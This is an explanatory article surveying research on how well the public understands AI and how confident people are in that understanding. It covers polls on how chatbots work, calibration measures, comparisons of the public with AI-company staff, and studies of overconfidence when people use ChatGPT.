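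A poor test could produce a low correlation even if people judged themselves well, because random errors in the scores would hide the relationship. This is a concern with the engineering students, because Das and colleagues report a reliability of only 0.53 for their test and 0.77 for the self-rating, where 1 would mean scores free of random error. The usual adjustment divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.07 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.11, and that is still very weak. Markus and colleagues had a much more reliable test (0.83) and found an even lower correlation.

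Self-ratings and tests may also measure different abilities. A person can truthfully say they are skilled at using a chatbot for everyday tasks without knowing what a token is. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by building their test and self-rating around the same four areas, but the scores still matched poorly. Scores on different tests match much better. Markus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between AICOS and a set of questions from two earlier tests.

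Markus and colleagues treat the 0.04 as evidence that their test measures something other than self-perception. That is reasonable, but the same figure is also a reason not to report MAILS scores as knowledge.

A low correlation between self-ratings and test scores doesn't mean that everyone overrates themselves. Zhang and colleagues identified a group of 43 teachers who rated themselves highly and did poorly on the test, but also a group of 59 who rated themselves low and scored near the average.

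To test whether GLAT scores predict practical performance, Jin and colleagues had 83 students with medical or nursing backgrounds interpret charts with the help of a chatbot. After adjusting for how well the students read charts and how they had done on a similar task without the chatbot, those who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did about 0.22 standard deviations better. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict performance, and if anything students who rated themselves higher did slightly worse. The sample was small and the GLAT result only just reached statistical significance, so this is modest evidence that the test measures something useful.

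### Predicting what a chatbot will do

The most direct way to measure structural understanding is to ask people to predict where a system will succeed or fail. A question might read: "How likely is a chatbot without web search to correctly give (a) the capital of France and (b) the title of a little-known academic's dissertation?" Someone who knows that models learn repeated facts better than rare ones will give a much higher figure for the capital. Someone who thinks the chatbot looks up answers in a database might give a high figure for both, because both facts are on record somewhere.

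In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini published an online quiz that asked visitors for the probability that GPT-4 would answer each of a series of questions correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) told people how a model had done on one question and asked how they expected it to do on another. The second approach is useful because it shows how people generalise. For example, a person who sees a chatbot solve a hard equation may assume that it can count the letters in a word.

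To score the predictions, researchers have to run the model many times. If it gives the right dissertation title in 5 attempts out of 100, a prediction of 10% is close and one of 90% is far off. The scores apply only to that model with those settings, and a new version could change them within months.

Prediction tasks are much harder to pass by repeating a phrase, but people can pass them without being able to explain how the system works. A heavy user may have learned from experience that chatbots invent references. This will help the user avoid many mistakes, but may not help with an unfamiliar task. Experts can also predict badly, because a model's abilities are uneven and knowing how it works in general isn't always enough to tell what it will do.

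### How sure, and how often right

To separate the uninformed from the confidently misinformed, researchers also have to ask respondents how confident they are. In 2008 Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three kinds of overconfidence.

Overestimation means thinking that one's performance was better than it was. A person who scores five out of ten on a quiz about AI but guesses that they scored seven has overestimated by two points. Overplacement means thinking that one's rank is higher than it is, as when someone who beat 40% of the other participants believes they beat 70%. Overprecision means being more certain that a belief is correct than one's accuracy justifies.

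These forms of overconfidence can move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores but also to think that others did better, while on easy tasks the pattern often reverses. A very hard AI quiz is therefore likely to produce overestimation, and an easy one overplacement. Neither result alone would show that AI makes people unusually overconfident. A high self-rating on MAILS is not evidence of any of the three forms unless researchers can compare it with a test score or some other standard.

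Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. For example, a survey could ask someone ten true-or-false questions about AI and, after each one, how likely their answer is to be correct, from 50% (a pure guess) to 100% (certain).

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
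| Average: 82% | 10 | 6 | 60% |

This person's confidence averaged 82%, but only 60% of their answers were right, so they were overconfident by 22 percentage points. They were certain of two of their four wrong answers. On the strictest definition, only those two are signs of being confidently misinformed. Graham found that people become less certain of wrong answers when they face the same question again, which is a reason to ask twice before counting even those two.

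The 22-point gap can hide errors because too much confidence on some questions can cancel out too little on others. Somebody could have a gap of zero and still be certain of several false claims. The Brier score, named after a meteorologist who used it to judge weather forecasts, avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately and then averaging the scores. Each answer's score is the square of the difference between the stated confidence, as a decimal, and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with complete certainty therefore scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so a lower average is better.

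The person in the table scores 0.34. Someone who said "50%" every time would score 0.25 whatever the answers were. This person got more than half the questions right, but their stated confidence was less accurate than if they had called every answer a guess. Ten questions are far too few to judge one person firmly, since each row of the table depends on three or four answers. Researchers usually pool the answers of many people.

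Asking for confidence after each answer also mixes overestimation with overprecision, because someone who is too sure of every answer will expect too high a score. A survey can isolate overprecision by asking for a range. For example, it could ask how many of 100 history questions a chatbot will answer correctly, and have people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true number. If the true number falls outside their ranges much more than 10% of the time, the ranges are too narrow.

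### Explaining it in writing

The most demanding method is to have people write an explanation, for instance: "Describe, step by step, what happens between someone sending a question to a chatbot and the answer appearing." Respondents have no options to recognise or guess from. They may also reveal false beliefs that researchers would not have thought to list, such as the idea that an employee types the difficult answers.

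A marker might give one point each for saying that the model learned patterns from text beforehand, that it builds the answer piece by piece, and that it doesn't check a store of correct answers unless it is connected to one. Someone who writes only "it predicts the next word" would get one of the three points. A follow-up question about which answers need checking would show whether the person can use the explanation.

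Marking written explanations takes time and judgement. Carolus and colleagues mention as an advantage of self-ratings that nobody has to interpret them. Two markers may disagree about a vague answer, so researchers normally have at least two people mark the same answers and report how often the markers agree. People who write easily may get more credit than they deserve, and people who dislike writing may leave out things they know. An online participant can also have a chatbot write the explanation.

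Writing an explanation can also make people think they understand less. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, apparently because they noticed gaps in their knowledge as they tried to write out the steps. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little or no drop for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking, so the effect was not just modesty after a difficult task.

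A chatbot seems likely to produce the same illusion because it is easy to use, its workings are hidden, and people have often heard short descriptions of it. Researchers have run versions of the test on other kinds of AI. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) had people rate their understanding of how either a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, before and after trying to explain it. The ratings fell further for the doctor, so people had overrated their understanding of human judgement more than their understanding of the machine. Chromik and colleagues (2021) showed people without technical training explanations of an AI system's individual predictions. Their sense of understanding the whole system decreased once the researchers examined their understanding.

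Rozenblit and Keil's procedure measures a change in confidence, but people can stay confident in a wrong explanation. Someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers might write, "It searches its database for my question and shows me the answer that matches." That explanation is complete and easy to write, so the writer may notice no gap and repeat their high rating. An expert who gets stuck on a detail might lower theirs. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have to grade the explanations for accuracy as well as compare the ratings.

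## What do people get wrong about how AI works and what it can do?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults four factual questions about AI. They weighted the sample to match the population, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points, and published the full dataset. The analysis of that dataset in *How do people think AI works?* gives these results:

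| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%; control robots: 5%; manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules: 33%; people typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What does AI do when someone asks it something? | Guesses which words should come next, using patterns it learned: 28% | Looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%; follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%; a person in the background writes each answer: 6% |
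| What are AI "hallucinations"? | AI making things up: 51% | AI creating images in its mind: 21%; AI getting overwhelmed by too many questions: 18% |

Most people knew what a chatbot is for, but far fewer knew how one learns or answers. Since 39% were right about learning and only 28% about answering, at least 11% of the public knew that AI had learned from text but chose a wrong account of how it replies. These two beliefs fit together if one imagines that the chatbot stored the text and now retrieves it.

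People who believe that programmers wrote the rules may instead expect AI to do only what its programmers foresaw, and may assume that a company can correct a bad answer by finding the faulty rule. The least popular answer, that a person writes each reply, is false for chatbots, but it isn't foolish to suspect that people are secretly doing an AI product's work. Prosecutors allege that this happened at the shopping app Nate.

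The 51% figure comes from a question about the meaning of the word "hallucination", so it is better evidence of whether people know the term than of whether they expect false answers from AI. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference, but has never heard that called a hallucination, could easily get the question wrong. The blog post nonetheless presents the figure as the share of people who understand that AI can make things up.

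Using chatbots made little difference to most of these answers. About 30% of respondents used one at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. Only 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot answers, and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as in the full sample. Non-users did slightly better than users on hallucinations (52% to 49%), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

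Frequent users did do better on the question of how AI learns, as did college graduates and the youngest adults. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules. Frequent users are often young and educated, so they may have learned this at school or from the news rather than from using a chatbot, which shows its answer but almost nothing about how the model produced it.

### How many people really knew?

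Some of the 28% who chose the right answer will have guessed. Suppose that everyone either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. A quarter of those who don't know will then be right by luck:

share who are right = share who know + (1 − share who know) ÷ 4

The right answer attracted 28% of the public. If everyone who didn't know it had guessed evenly among the four options, that would mean only 4% knew the answer, and each wrong answer would have attracted 24%. The wrong answers actually attracted 45%, 21% and 6%, so the people who didn't know can't have guessed evenly.

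If these guesses were spread evenly across the four options, at most 6% of the public picked any one option by guessing, because only 6% chose the human writer. At least 22% therefore knew the right answer, and at least 39% believed the database answer.

These figures may be too high, because people who guessed could probably rule out the human writer. If their guesses were split evenly among the other three options, up to 21% of the public could have picked each one by guessing, since 21% chose the prewritten script. In that case, as few as 7% knew how a chatbot answers.

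| Assumption | Knew | Believed "database" | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who didn't know guessed evenly among four options (contradicted by the answers) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| As many people as possible guessed evenly among four options | 22% | 39% | 24% |
| As many people as possible guessed evenly among the three plausible options | 7% | 24% | 63% |
| Nobody guessed | 28% | 45% | 0% |

(The people missing from the second, third and fourth rows believed one of the other wrong answers.)

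More people chose the database answer than would have if everyone had guessed evenly among the options. Picking at random among the three plausible options would have given more right answers than the public did. But this doesn't prove that 24% of Americans held the belief before anyone asked. People who are guessing may favor "database", and a survey would have to ask how sure they were to distinguish those guesses from firm beliefs.

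Guessing has much less effect on the results for the question about what chatbots do. Each of the three wrong answers was chosen by 4% or 5% of respondents, roughly what we would expect if a few people picked at random. The standard correction for guessing gives an estimate of 81% who knew the answer, and subtracting the share who chose the least popular answer gives 82%.

### Was "database" the wrong answer?

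By August 2025 the leading chatbots could search the web, so the database answer was partly true. A respondent who had just watched a chatbot look up that day's news might reasonably have thought that answer was closer to the truth than "guessing".

The answer that counted as correct has problems too. It leaves out the further training that chatbots receive, and the word "guessing" suggests that the result is mostly luck. Someone who had seen a chatbot solve a difficult equation might reject that option because of that word.

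The 72% who got this question wrong include an unknown number of people with a partly correct picture. But 27% chose the prewritten script or the human writer, and those answers are wrong whether web search is on or off. The word "exact" also matters, because a person who expects an exact, stored answer has less reason to check it.

A fairer question would specify a chatbot with web search turned off and offer "it writes a new answer using patterns it learned from text" as the correct option. If far fewer people then chose the database, web search would explain part of the original result.

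Everyday use of chatbots probably encourages people to confuse them with search engines. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, one of the most common uses. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and only 3% named search engines. But someone who thinks of ChatGPT first could still believe that it works like Google.

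### Students, Australians and invented references

Students did no better on the similar question in the GLAT, which 27% answered correctly. The wrong options differed from Searchlight's, so the results are not strictly comparable, but neither suggests that this knowledge is common.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) summarises a more favourable finding from Australia. In a 2020 study, Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba found that most participants had a sufficient working understanding of AI, even if they described themselves as lacking knowledge. These participants underrated their knowledge, unlike people who are confidently misinformed. But people can have a working understanding of AI without knowing how a chatbot composes a sentence, and the study predates ChatGPT.

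In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, China, 129 people rated the reasoning in two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one written by a person and one by AI. The AI text cited studies that did not exist. Some readers who preferred it praised its evidence and references, although around nine in ten participants correctly identified it as AI-written when asked at the end. People can evidently recognise AI writing without knowing which parts of it to check. The paper gives no count of how many readers credited the invented studies, so it can't show how common this mistake is.

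Cun and colleagues also conclude that preconceptions about AI biased the ratings. Readers who marked the AI text down tended to say that AI writing lacks logic and depth, while those who marked it up tended to call AI writing clear and logical. But in the first part of the study, readers gave these opinions after reading the texts. The AI text may have shaped their opinion of AI, or it may have been weaker than the other text. A single pair of texts isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

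### Marking beliefs about abilities

Questions about what AI can do need a date as well as an answer. The events described in earlier sections are enough to mark several common claims:

| Claim | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard | True since July 2025 | True |
| AI can produce new mathematics that requires original insight | False, according to most experts | True |
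| A chatbot without web search is a reliable source for the title of an obscure dissertation | False | Probably false, because rare facts are hard to learn |
| An AI system is conscious | Disputed | Disputed |

The same person could easily underestimate AI by denying, in August 2025, that it could do olympiad geometry, and overestimate it by trusting a dissertation title it had invented. Few people would expect a machine that can do the geometry to make up the title, since a human expert with that ability would simply say they didn't know it.

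For Anthropic's Public Record series (Anthropic, 2026), YouGov surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how well AI could then perform 14 workplace tasks. They rated it highest on research, where 75% said it was as good as humans or better, and lowest on service and support, where 44% said so.

It is hard to say whether the 75% were right. If "research" means finding and summarising published material, chatbots with web search were already very fast in late 2025, though they made mistakes that a careful person would not. If it means making scientific discoveries, most experts still thought that AI could not supply the necessary insights. The answer also depends on whether the human in the comparison is a professor or a new trainee. The question is useful for ranking tasks by how capable people think AI is at them, but not for judging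 whether those people are right.

The same survey measured attitudes, which have no right answer. It found that 64% of respondents worried that AI would take jobs, and 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. Attitudes don't simply follow from beliefs about what AI can do. Even for research and data analysis, where people rated AI most highly, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

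Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about jobs, compared with 70% of people who never used it at work. Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may build useful skills or reveal AI's limitations. That may be so, but the survey did not test what users had learned. The Searchlight results give some reason to doubt this, because regular users knew no more than other people about how a chatbot produces its answers.

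### The same present, a different future

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, August 2026) is the best recent comparison of the public with insiders. Anthropic asked mostly the same questions of 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own employees. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, and were told to ignore whether any employer would use it. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

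The two groups broadly agreed about what AI could already do, according to a Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). This is encouraging because Anthropic's staff use some of the most advanced models every day. But it doesn't mean that most individuals were right, since the averages of two groups can match even if many people in one group overrate AI and many others in it underrate AI.

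They disagreed sharply about the future:

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% | over half |

(The two questions about their own work went only to adults with jobs.)

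The two groups could both be right about work, because their jobs are different. A roofer might correctly expect AI to do little roofing by 2030, while a programmer correctly expects it to do most of the programming. Their experience with AI differs too. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts a task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

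The question about a Nobel-level discovery is a better comparison, since both groups were forecasting the same event. But the 39% leaves out people who chose "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% depending on the question, so the figure is between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. The employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, so the uninformed among them couldn't be identified and left out, as many were in the other group.

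Anthropic's employees aren't neutral judges either. They chose to work at a company whose plans depend on rapid progress, and many stand to gain financially if it happens. They may also have seen models the public hasn't. A large gap between the groups could mean that the public hasn't caught up with the facts, that the staff are too optimistic, or both.

Later events support the staff's forecast. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only three months after the survey. It is debatable whether that counts as a Nobel-level discovery by AI, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, a human mathematician took part, and discoveries in medicine or physics usually need experiments. But anyone who thought AI would contribute nothing on that scale before the end of 2030 had underestimated it. The public may already have been changing its mind, because the share expecting such a discovery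 rose to 44% when the pollsters repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September.

The report also gives forecasts of economic growth, which Sacher and colleagues calculated by entering each person's answers about emails and discoveries into an economic model. The typical American's expectations implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, compared with 17.1% for the typical employee. Respondents need not have believed either number, or even thought about economic growth, so these forecasts are not evidence that Americans are misinformed about it.

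People who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among the public and the staff. The two groups seem to disagree mostly about how capable AI will become.

### Can AI be creative?

Some people think AI will never do certain things because it lacks a mind. Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry and 212 members of the public whether AI systems can be creative. 74% of the public strongly believed they cannot, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Most people in both groups also said AI cannot generate art.

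Loakman and Lin recruited their survey participants in 2025 through university email lists, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, so the sample doesn't represent the public of any country. Most participants lived in Europe, and 30% of those counted as the public worked in technology. The results also depend on which experts are surveyed. Among the practitioners in this survey, 33% expected AI to have a good effect on society in the long term, compared with 56% of the American experts in an earlier Pew survey.

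Whether the 74% were wrong depends on what creativity means. If it requires intention or lived experience, as some philosophers of art believe, nothing a system produces can settle the question. If it means producing new and valuable ideas, a flat denial was already debatable in 2025 and became very hard to defend after the Riemann proof. Loakman and Lin end by calling for a public that is better informed about AI. That may be good advice, but a difference of opinion about art and creativity isn't evidence that the public lacks information.

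A survey from May 2024 suggests how beliefs about minds could lead people to misjudge what AI can do. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view, as people do when they see a colour or are in pain. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No more than half of the researchers thought so for any ability on the list.

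Someone who believes that writing a complex book takes inner experience, and that AI has none, should conclude that AI can't write one. If an AI system then produces a good novel, that person has to decide either that writing it didn't take inner experience or that the system has some. Dreksler and colleagues didn't follow people over time to see which they choose.

### Is believing in AI consciousness a mistake?

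In 2022 an engineer at Google said publicly that one of the company's language models had become sentient, and many experts dismissed the claim. It would be easy to assume that the public is much more ready than researchers to believe such things. The survey by Dreksler and colleagues gives little support for that. These are the median probabilities that each group gave for the existence of an AI system with subjective experience:

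| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the survey (May 2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Researchers' and the public's overall forecasts did not differ significantly, although the public gave more weight to "never". A minority in each group had quite different views from the median. The average probability for May 2024 was 12% among researchers and 16% among the public, so some people must have given high figures. Both groups put their confidence in their forecasts at only a little over 50%.

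Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so those who did may not be typical of their field. But the invitation did not reveal the exact topic, which makes it less likely that people joined because they had strong views on consciousness.

Loakman and Lin found that the public was more sceptical than practitioners. Asked whether AI can think and be conscious, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5, public respondents averaged 1.44 and practitioners 2.22. The two surveys used very different samples and questions. Asking about thinking and consciousness together also makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone may believe that AI thinks without believing that it feels anything. Together, the surveys give no good reason to call the public unusually credulous.

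Even a large gap would not have shown that the public was wrong. Researchers who build AI systems are experts on how the software works, but scientists and philosophers still disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it in anything other than a human. People who think a chatbot may be conscious are therefore taking a side in an open dispute, as are people who are certain it can't be. AI companies also disagree publicly. Anthropic has begun to assess whether its models might have welfare that matters, while Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called such research "premature, and frankly dangerous".

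People can still be wrong about the state of that dispute, as were those who claimed in 2024 that most AI researchers believed their systems were already conscious, or that researchers had ruled out the possibility for good.

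## Are the people who are wrong also sure of themselves?

In the Searchlight poll, 45% of Americans chose the database answer, but nobody asked them how sure they were.

Few studies seem to have tested people on facts about AI and also asked how sure they were of their answers. Researchers know more about related questions, such as whether people can judge their own work with a chatbot.

### Feeling informed about AI

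*An artificial intelligence perspective* (Said, Potinteu and colleagues, 2023) examined how knowledge and confidence shape the way people see AI's risks and benefits. A later survey of nursing students, *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students*, cites the study for the finding that knowledge of AI influences how people assess its benefits. That finding is about attitudes, so it doesn't show how many people were both wrong and sure of themselves.

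In *Diversity in people's reluctance to use medical artificial intelligence*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared what people knew about medical AI with how well they felt they understood it. They gave two groups of online volunteers a three-question multiple-choice test and asked them to rate their understanding from 1 to 5.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 328 | 388 |
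| Average test score | 1.12 out of 3 | 1.45 out of 3 |
| Average felt understanding | 3.40 out of 5 | 3.48 out of 5 |
| Correlation between the two | 0.05 | −0.02 |

More than half the answers were wrong, yet people on average rated their understanding above the middle of the scale. Those who did badly on the test felt about as well informed as those who did well. But people who felt they understood medical AI were noticeably more willing to use it.

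This suggests confident error but doesn't show it. A three-question test is a crude measure and could miss a real link between knowledge and felt understanding. The rating was also general, so someone might feel they understand medical AI in outline and still know they are guessing on the third question. And the participants were about 30 years old on average, with nearly 16 years of education, so they don't represent any country's population.

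Children seem to be more modest about what they know. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes several false ideas about AI, including that it comes with its knowledge already installed, which is close to the database belief. Only 18.4% of the pupils rated their own knowledge of AI as good, while 38.5% rated it as low. Another 16.4% said they didn't know or couldn't explain either what AI is or how it works.

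One pupil in that last group still rated their knowledge of AI 3 out of 5. The researchers suggest that a middle rating can be a kind of average between knowing little about how AI works and knowing more about where people use it. Adults who use ChatGPT every day may rate themselves the same way.

Self-ratings may be more informative when people specifically rate their knowledge. Markus and colleagues found almost no correlation between a short version of the MAILS self-rating scale and their test. But *Meta AI literacy scale*, a validation of a short version of MAILS, found that self-ratings and test scores correlated, apparently because of the part in which people rate how well they know and understand AI. So people may have some idea of how much they know.

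### Thirteen right, seventeen expected

The most widely discussed study of AI and overconfidence tested people on logic problems, not on facts about AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people in the United States 20 problems from the test American law schools use for admissions. Participants had ChatGPT open next to each problem and had to send it at least one message before they answered. The researchers reported the study in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which a journal later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

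Participants using ChatGPT solved 12.98 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.50. Nobody scored above 16, so the average guess was higher than the best score. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it. Many participants had just passed on its answers, and 59% described relying on it heavily.

After each problem, participants also moved a slider from "unsure" to "certain". The average setting was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. The settings weren't probabilities, so 77 doesn't mean that people saw a 77% chance of being right. But their confidence was a weak guide to whether they had made a mistake. If you took one right and one wrong answer from the same person and picked the one with higher confidence, you would pick the right answer only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

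Perhaps people were careless because nothing depended on their guesses. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised a small bonus for guessing one's score accurately, and added a group who worked without AI:

| | Problems solved | Problems people thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

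In the second study, people overestimated their scores by nearly four problems whether or not they had ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the headline of Aalto University's own account, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first study gives the headline more support, since the researchers estimated a larger bias among their ChatGPT users than among 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for earlier research. The second study's comparison is fairer in one respect, because both groups had the same instructions and the same bonus. But the researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the other, nearly all for finishing too quickly. Careless people may also be bad at guessing their scores, so the uneven exclusions may have affected the comparison.

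Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. Readers could easily conclude that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said something close to this in Aalto University's account: AI literacy may be very technical, and it isn't really helping people work well with AI.

But the study measured literacy with SNAIL, in which people rate themselves, and didn't test what they knew. The correlation between self-rated technical understanding and overestimation was 0.21, so one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. The scale's other two parts, critical appraisal and practical use, had even weaker correlations that could have been due to chance. A simple explanation is that some people rate themselves generously on everything. Someone who rates their understanding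 of AI highly will probably also rate their logic highly, even if they have never learned anything about either.

Other experiments do suggest that AI can make people surer of wrong answers. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* summarizes one in its title. It also describes research at the Wharton business school in which people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time and reported more confidence than people working without AI. These results may differ from the law-school study's because of the quality of the advice. ChatGPT was right on about two-thirds of the logic problems there and raised people's scores, so their higher opinion of their performance was partly justified.

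*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews research on how this confidence might arise. In an experiment with 301 people, longer explanations from a language model made them more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed there after the AI was gone. A chatbot that gave a long, fluent and false account of how it works might have the same effect, though neither experiment tested that.

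### Spotting AI-made videos

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, studied beliefs that are at least about what AI produces. They recruited 973 American adults in November 2025, with quotas for age, gender and race. Participants watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with AI, and said which ones were AI-made. Participants predicted their scores beforehand and rated their certainty after each video.

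On average, the participants judged their own performance accurately. They expected to get 61.9% of the videos right and got 62.5%. Their average certainty was 63.7%. If Americans were generally overconfident about AI, it would probably have shown up here, because the task was hard and random guessing would have got half the videos right.

They did rank themselves too high relative to other people, by 12.8 percentile points. Part of that gap may come from the way the researchers calculated it. Participants ranked themselves among 100 American adults, but the researchers compared those answers with each person's rank among the other participants. People who sign up for online studies may be better than most Americans at spotting AI videos, in which case some of those who seemed to overrate themselves were right.

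An average can also conceal large errors in opposite directions. Xue and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by score. These are the results for the lowest and highest:

| | Lowest-scoring quarter | Highest-scoring quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos judged correctly | 45% | 82% |
| Expected to judge correctly | 59% | 64% |
| Average certainty | 62% | 67% |
| Actual rank (percentile) | 13th | 90th |
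| Rank they gave themselves | 59th | 67th |

The people who did worst greatly overestimated how well they would do, and the people who did best underestimated it. In *The Illusion of Knowing*, Liao, Chuan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a two-round study in which 506 people assessed the accuracy of AI-generated health information. The strength of the pattern depended on how much people already knew about cancer.

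Both studies call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. In 1999 they reported that people who did badly on tests of logic, grammar and humour greatly overrated themselves. They proposed that people need the same skills to do a task well as to notice that they have done it badly. If so, the people who know least about AI would be the least able to recognise how little they know, which is roughly what critics of AI marketing fear. But low scorers can appear to overrate themselves even when everyone judges themselves perfectly.

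### How luck can look like overconfidence

Suppose 200 people take a 20-question test. Half of them get 8 right on average, and the other half get 12. Everyone knows their own average and gives it as their guess of their score. On the day, half of each group are lucky and score two points above their average, while the other half are unlucky and score two points below it.

| Score on the day | Number of people | Average guess | Apparent error |
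|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 | 8 | 2 too high |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | none |
| 14 | 50 | 12 | 2 too low |

Everyone has judged their ability correctly, but the lowest scorers seem overconfident and the highest scorers seem too modest. This happens because sorting people by score puts the unlucky at the bottom and the lucky at the top. If the 50 people who scored 6 took a second test, they would average 8, as they had guessed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. A less reliable test makes the false pattern stronger because luck affects the scores more.

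Luck probably explains much of the pattern in the video study. Someone with a 62.5% chance of judging each video correctly would get about 11 of the 18 right on average, but could easily get 9 or 13. If everyone had that same ability, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 2.1 videos, and the actual figure was about 2.5. Comparing the squares of these numbers suggests that luck accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in scores and real differences in ability for the rest.

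From this, we would expect the lowest quarter to get about 57% right on a second set of videos instead of 45%, and the highest quarter about 69% instead of 82%. The lowest quarter had predicted 59%, so on this estimate they were overconfident by 2 points rather than 14. The calculation is rough because it treats all the videos as equally hard, but it shows that luck may account for most of their apparent overconfidence.

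The lowest quarter ranked themselves 46 places too high, while the highest quarter ranked themselves only 23 places too low, and this difference needs a further explanation. If people had no idea how they compared with others and all placed themselves at the 63rd percentile, the average answer, the lowest quarter would be 50 places too high and the highest quarter 27 too low, close to the real results. Most people seem to have thought they were a little better than average, whatever their ability. Good and bad judges of video share this error, so it doesn't require the worst ones to be especially blind to their own ability.

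*With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a report on a study of attitudes to science, describes the Dunning-Kruger pattern the same way. If people judged themselves perfectly, their confidence would rise in a straight line with their knowledge. The Dunning-Kruger effect predicts a weak relationship or none, which looks much like confidence and knowledge being unrelated.

Researchers can deal with the problem by sorting people by their scores on one test and comparing their guesses with their scores on another. They can also avoid subtracting test scores from self-ratings, because an unluckily low score automatically raises the figure for overconfidence. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which analyses how Canadian adults judged their performance in an international survey of skills, rejects the subtraction for this reason. The survey has no questions about AI, so the paper treats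 overconfidence in it only as a stand-in for the risk of trusting AI too much.

Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that treats test scores as an imperfect measure of skill. The model separates a general tendency to overestimate from any extra difficulty that less skilled people have in judging themselves. A value of 1 means there is no such extra difficulty. The value was 1.78 for the 3,543 people who had worked without AI, so the Dunning-Kruger effect remained after the correction. It was 1.01 for the ChatGPT users, so the effect had disappeared among them.

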